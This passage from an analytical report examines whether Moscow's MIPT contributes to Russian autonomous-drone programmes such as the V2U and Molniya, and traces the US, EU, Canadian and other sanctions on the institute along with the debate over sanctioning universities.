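A patent can also cover an invention that nobody has built. The investigation comes from a country at war with Russia, and its claim about Gavrilov is best treated as a lead that anyone with the patent numbers could check.

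The subjects fit the image recognition and reconnaissance work of MIPT's laboratory of special-purpose digital systems, but Gavrilov's connection with that laboratory is unconfirmed. The radar project with NPO Almaz remains the better documented case of military research at MIPT, although it did not concern drones.

### Fielded weapons

Russia's most advanced known case of drone autonomy is the V2U, a small drone with strike and reconnaissance versions. Bondar concludes, largely from wreckage, that it is probably the first fully autonomous unmanned system that Russia has used in combat. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication, so Ukrainian jammers had no radio link to disrupt. These later drones carried enough computing power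 to navigate and choose targets by camera.

V2Us also seem to work in groups of six or seven. Bondar infers from footage that each drone may use its camera to recognise the others by the distinctive markings on their wings. T-invariant described a similar technique in March 2025, but knew of no system in service that used it. Two months later, according to a report that Bondar cites, seven V2Us detected a crowd of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked.

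The missing modem is good evidence that nobody was steering the later drones, but the attack near civilians suggests that these drones may not choose targets well.

Simpler autonomy is already common. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap strike drone that volunteers first built in garages, has basic AI. Once an operator picks a target, the drone can stay on course towards it if the radio link fails. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets.

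Some Molniyas may since have become more autonomous. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes one that had no visible control antenna and hit a Ukrainian facility. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president, said in September 2026 that Russia had autonomous versions of both the V2U and the Molniya and had overtaken Ukraine in this technology. RT (2026), a Russian state outlet, published his remark along with praise from Russian experts. Beskrestnov's admission is more credible than the praise because it was unwelcome news for his own side.

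No public evidence traces any of these weapons to MIPT. The United States alleges that the university has built military drones, but Bondar does not mention MIPT in the CSIS study. In its case studies, Bondar credits companies, volunteer engineers and another state institute, GosNIIAS, which helped to develop a system for retraining the neural networks of military drones. Molfar and AIN attribute the image-matching system on Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile to a different institute, which specialises in automation and hydraulics. They also report that the Molniya, Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones have a newer visual-navigation module, whose developer is unconfirmed.

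MIPT's closest known link to a drone in Bondar's study is through Kronstadt, a partner in the institute's drone degree. Kronstadt is a poor example of military AI. It has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no sign that it had fielded one, and its Orion drone is essentially a piloted aircraft with some automated help. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

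Camera navigation alone is not enough to link a weapon to MIPT, because other Russian institutions are working on similar methods. The St Petersburg Federal Research Centre (СПб ФИЦ РАН) has a prototype that guides a swarm of drones with ordinary satellite images when radio interference blocks other methods. The Moscow Aviation Institute is developing a system that flies without GPS and detects people in the video, according to TASS's *Moscow Aviation Institute develops autonomous UAV navigation system to detect people*.

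Software is also harder to trace to its maker than hardware. Bondar could sort 705 AI-related components from recovered Russian drones by their manufacturers' home countries. Code seldom contains such clear evidence of who wrote it, particularly when developers adapt freely available foreign models, as Russian developers often do. A fielded drone could therefore be using an MIPT algorithm without anyone outside Russia having recognised it.

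## Sanctions on MIPT and the dispute over its military role

The United States restricted exports to MIPT in November 2021, three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. No other Russian university was under sanctions at that point, according to T-invariant. By 2025 almost all of Ukraine's partners had sanctioned MIPT, though Australia had not. The legal grounds differ, and some have little to do with military work.

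| Date | Authority | Stated ground | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2021 | US Commerce Department, Military End-User List | Making military products for a military end-user | Licence needed for specified items, with refusal presumed |
| 24 February 2022 | US Commerce Department, Entity List | Military end-user | Licence needed for nearly all items, with a policy of denial |
| 25 February 2022 | European Union | None specific to MIPT | Near-total ban on dual-use exports |
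| 8 April 2022 | Canada | Part of a defence sector that supports the violation of Ukraine's sovereignty | Ban on almost all dealings |
| 4 May 2022 | United Kingdom | Affiliation with the Russian government | Asset freeze |
| 8 June 2022 | New Zealand | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 2 August 2022 | US State Department | Operating in Russia's defence sector | Blocking sanctions |
| 2023 | Switzerland and Japan | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
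| July 2026 | US Department of War, Section 1286 list | Risk to US-funded research | No Pentagon money for joint fundamental research |

### The first US listing

In US export rules, the term "military end-user" covers armed services, national guards, national police, intelligence bodies and any organisation that supports military end uses, such as developing, producing or maintaining weapons. A university could therefore qualify even if most of its staff and students have no connection to the military.

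A committee from the US Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined at times by the Treasury, decides which organisations to add to the Entity List. It listed MIPT for "production of military end-use products for a military end-user", according to the Federal Register's *Addition of Entities and Revision of Entries on the Entity List* (2021). The published evidence against MIPT was limited to one sentence, and the notice does not include a product, a customer or a date.

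Such short reasons are normal. The same notice added 27 companies, laboratories and individuals, mostly in China and Pakistan, to a different list and gave about as little detail about why. The committee may have had unpublished evidence, but outsiders cannot check it. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

Russia rejected the claim as soon as the document became public on 24 November. Anatoly Antonov, then the Russian ambassador in Washington, said it did "not hold water", according to *US Claims About Moscow Institute Being Military End User* (2021), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

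MIPT's own response was milder. In TASS's *MIPT hopes to continue cooperation with US institutions*, the rector, Dmitry Livanov, said the decision had surprised the university and he hoped it would not affect work with American universities and research institutes. In the remarks TASS quoted, he neither confirmed nor denied that MIPT made military products.

### The listings after the invasion

On the day of the invasion, the Commerce Department moved MIPT to its stricter Entity List. Exporters now needed a licence to send MIPT anything under US export controls except basic food and medicine, and the department's policy was to refuse applications. The controls also cover goods made abroad with certain American technology or software. This matters for AI research because factories in Asia use American technology to make most advanced AI chips.

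The department explained the move in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), without making any new claim about MIPT's work. The department had tightened the rules for all Russian military end-users, so it transferred 45 of them at once, including the Defence Ministry, and removed every Russian entry from the Military End-User List.

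The EU acted a day later. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022) lets member states approve dual-use exports to listed bodies, including MIPT, only in an emergency that threatens health, safety or the environment, or under a contract signed before 26 February 2022 if the exporter applied by the end of April. The same limits apply to technical help and financing. The regulation does not freeze MIPT's assets or give a reason for listing it. Because it names many of the same organisations as the American rule, it is weak evidence that the EU investigated MIPT separately.

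Canada went further by banning almost all dealings with MIPT, including services. According to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2022), the 33 bodies they added belong to a defence sector that directly or indirectly supports the violation of Ukraine's sovereignty. MIPT was the only university among them. The others include Kronstadt, a partner in MIPT's drone degree, and the automation and hydraulics institute that Molfar and AIN link to the Kh-101 missile. The Canadian government gave reasons for the group as a whole, without any specific to MIPT.

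Lursoft's *Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology*, an entry on a Latvian business-data site, dates the British listing to 4 May 2022. The British government's reason, copied in Firmas.lv's *Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology*, is that MIPT benefits from or supports the Russian government by doing business as a body affiliated with it. This reason does not depend on military work, and many state universities could meet the same test.

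The dates for New Zealand, Switzerland and Japan come from T-invariant. OpenSanctions, a database that combines official lists, also shows MIPT on all three countries' lists and on Ukraine's.

### The US drone allegation

The State Department made the most detailed public accusations against MIPT on 2 August 2022, when it imposed blocking sanctions. These freeze any MIPT property in the United States or in American hands. Americans also cannot give MIPT money, goods or services, or receive them from it, without a licence or an exemption. In the US Department of State's *Imposing Additional Costs on Russia for Its Continued War Against Ukraine* (2022), the department said that MIPT:

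- had developed drones for Russia's military, intended for use in direct contact with enemy forces
- had won a Defence Ministry award for developing technologies in the interests of the armed forces
- advertised its focus on research and development in defence and security
- had worked with a leading fighter-aircraft developer on a visualisation system related to such aircraft
- had a laboratory that supported the military space sector
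- belonged to a consortium that trained specialists for the defence industry
- had carried out research projects with a Russian defence research organisation.

Some of these claims are consistent with what MIPT has published about itself. It reported an award for a reconnaissance system at the Defence Ministry's arms exhibition, and it has base departments at makers of military space systems. The State Department may have meant a different award and laboratory. Hryn'ova also mentions a training consortium, but it is unclear whether that claim has a separate origin.

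The drone claim is the most serious and the hardest to check, because the State Department did not name a model, a contract, a military customer or a date. It said what the drones were for but not that Russian troops had used them. The four systems that MIPT has announced since 2024 came later, so they do not support the claim.

A direct accusation from a government with its own intelligence services is stronger evidence than a shared course or a consortium. But that government was also arming Ukraine, and the public evidence is not enough to confirm the accusation. If the accusation is true, the work would count as a project with a stated military purpose on the scale used for MIPT's research, but this would not show that MIPT's work is in a fielded weapon.

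The State Department sanctioned MIPT for operating in Russia's defence sector. On the same day, it sanctioned Skoltech, a research university outside Moscow, for operating in the technology sector, and cited Skoltech's donors and partners in the arms industry as additional information.

Skoltech's president replied the next day in the *President's address* (2022), denying that Skoltech did secret research for the military and saying that the West wanted to exhaust Russia's intellectual potential. The address cited MIPT's earlier listing as a sign that Skoltech's own was to be expected. Whether MIPT replied to the drone allegation is unconfirmed.

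### The rectors' letter

By then Livanov and MIPT's president, Nikolai Kudryavtsev, had signed a March 2022 open letter from the Russian Union of Rectors that supported the invasion. Their signatures are evidence of the leadership's public position, but not of weapons research.

Pro-war letters may not reveal what their signatories privately thought. T-invariant has a recording of a meeting that month at the Lebedev Physical Institute in Moscow, which had published its own pro-war letter. Its director, Nikolai Kolachevsky, indicated that government bodies had initiated the letter after many staff signed an anti-war one. He feared that the institute would never receive state work again if it responded wrongly. Whether MIPT's leaders faced similar pressure is unconfirmed.

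### The Section 1286 list

The main US restrictions were still in place in 2026. MIPT was on the Entity List on 28 April, according to Base's *Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology*, an entry on a site that compiles government data.

In July the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, updated a list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk to American research. The list takes its name from Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law. The department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes MIPT. It is unconfirmed whether the update added MIPT or kept an earlier entry.

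Since the 2026 fiscal year began in October 2025, the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research that involves a listed institution or its equipment. Researchers who apply for Pentagon funding must disclose their ties to such institutions, and working with even one scientist from a listed institution may harm their chances. The University of Illinois tells its researchers to be extremely cautious before starting, continuing or expanding even informal collaborations.

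The Department of War made a different kind of accusation from the one about drones. It said it had confirmed that the 130 institutions, in China, Russia and Iran, engaged in activities that made the misappropriation of US-funded research more likely. RFE/RL's *Пентагон признал 33 российских вуза и НИИ угрозой нацбезопасности США* (2026) noted that the department did not explain why it had chosen any particular institution. The 33 Russian entries include a naval academy, a torpedo maker and a marine biology centre. Inclusion is therefore poor evidence that an institution makes weapons.

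### Should governments sanction universities?

T-invariant counted 53 Russian research and educational organisations, including 17 universities, on at least one Western sanctions list by late 2025. It could not find sanctions on several others with apparent ties to the arms industry: the nuclear university MEPhI, the polytechnics in St Petersburg and Tomsk, the military engineering university Voenmekh, and Dubna State University. Of these five, only Tomsk Polytechnic is on the 2026 Section 1286 list, which does not freeze assets or ban exports.

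The gaps make the lists unreliable as a ranking of military importance. They do not show that MIPT's listing was a mistake, since governments could instead add the missing universities. Igor Lipsits, an economist who helped found Moscow's Higher School of Economics, told T-invariant that nobody had systematically analysed the role of Russian universities for sanctions policy.

Oleg Itskhoki, an economist at Harvard, thinks the sanctioned research bodies ended up on the lists largely by accident. He argues that the United States mainly wanted to cut Russia's energy profits, and that universities play no significant role in Russia's ability to wage war. Accident may explain why the lists are patchy, but it is a poor explanation for MIPT's inclusion, because the Commerce Department singled out MIPT before the invasion and both US departments cited defence work.

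The second point is stronger in the short term, because closing a teaching department would not stop production at a missile factory this year. Over a decade, though, an arms industry needs new engineers, and MIPT trains some of them.

Timothy Frye, a political scientist at Columbia University, told T-invariant that poorly targeted sanctions could hurt people who should be helped, and that an overly restrictive approach would probably do more harm than good. Frye admitted to having no good idea how to support such people, because public help from the West could expose them to punishment by the Russian state. At MIPT, sanctions on the whole university also affect students who train at biology institutes or internet companies and have no part in defence work.

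Elsewhere, Canada has often sanctioned particular laboratories or centres rather than the whole university. It did so in six of the nine cases that T-invariant counted, including that of a quantum technology centre at Moscow State University. This spares more people, but it is harder to enforce when laboratories can share equipment and staff. Enforcement would be particularly difficult at MIPT, whose special-purpose laboratory has worked on both military reconnaissance and wildlife counts.

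### Effects on research

There is little direct evidence of how sanctions have affected AI researchers at MIPT. American suppliers cannot legally sell the university AI processors without a licence, which the Commerce Department intends to refuse, but it is unconfirmed how many processors MIPT has or whether it buys them through intermediaries. In February 2023 the United States also put the Advanced Research Foundation, one of MIPT's funders, on the Entity List for seeking American goods in support of Russia's military (Federal Register, 2023).

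Both the listings and broader policies have hurt joint projects. In June 2022 the White House's *Guidance on Scientific and Technological Cooperation with the Russian Federation* announced that the US government would wind down research ties with institutions affiliated with the Russian government. Projects begun before the invasion could finish, but agencies would not start new ones in the affected fields.

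Some partners had left before sanctions required them to. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology says it ended its programme with Skoltech on 25 February 2022 because of the invasion. The US sanctioned Skoltech more than five months later. Philips and Bosch also broke off their contracts with Skoltech that spring. It is unconfirmed which American or European partners left MIPT.

A researcher who studies the international work of Russian universities told T-invariant anonymously that exchanges, conferences and joint research had fallen sharply, and that Western internships for Russian students had almost disappeared. Some journals banned Russian authors openly and others quietly, especially those at sanctioned universities. The researcher attributed these losses to both the war and the sanctions lists, and said that publication in international journals had recently begun to recover.

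Conditions seem worse at the Lebedev institute, which is under US and EU sanctions. T-invariant reports that scientists there find it practically impossible to publish in leading journals or buy good equipment from Europe and the United States. Even those who oppose the war struggle to find jobs abroad, because employers reject candidates who have worked at a sanctioned institute. MIPT's AI researchers may face the same problem, though T-invariant does not report on them specifically.

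Links with China have replaced some of what Russian science lost. MIPT's joint work on RadarSFEMOS, for example, became public three years after most of the sanctions. The View-of-Delft test data came from the Netherlands, but its creators had published it for other researchers, so MIPT did not need a Dutch partner.
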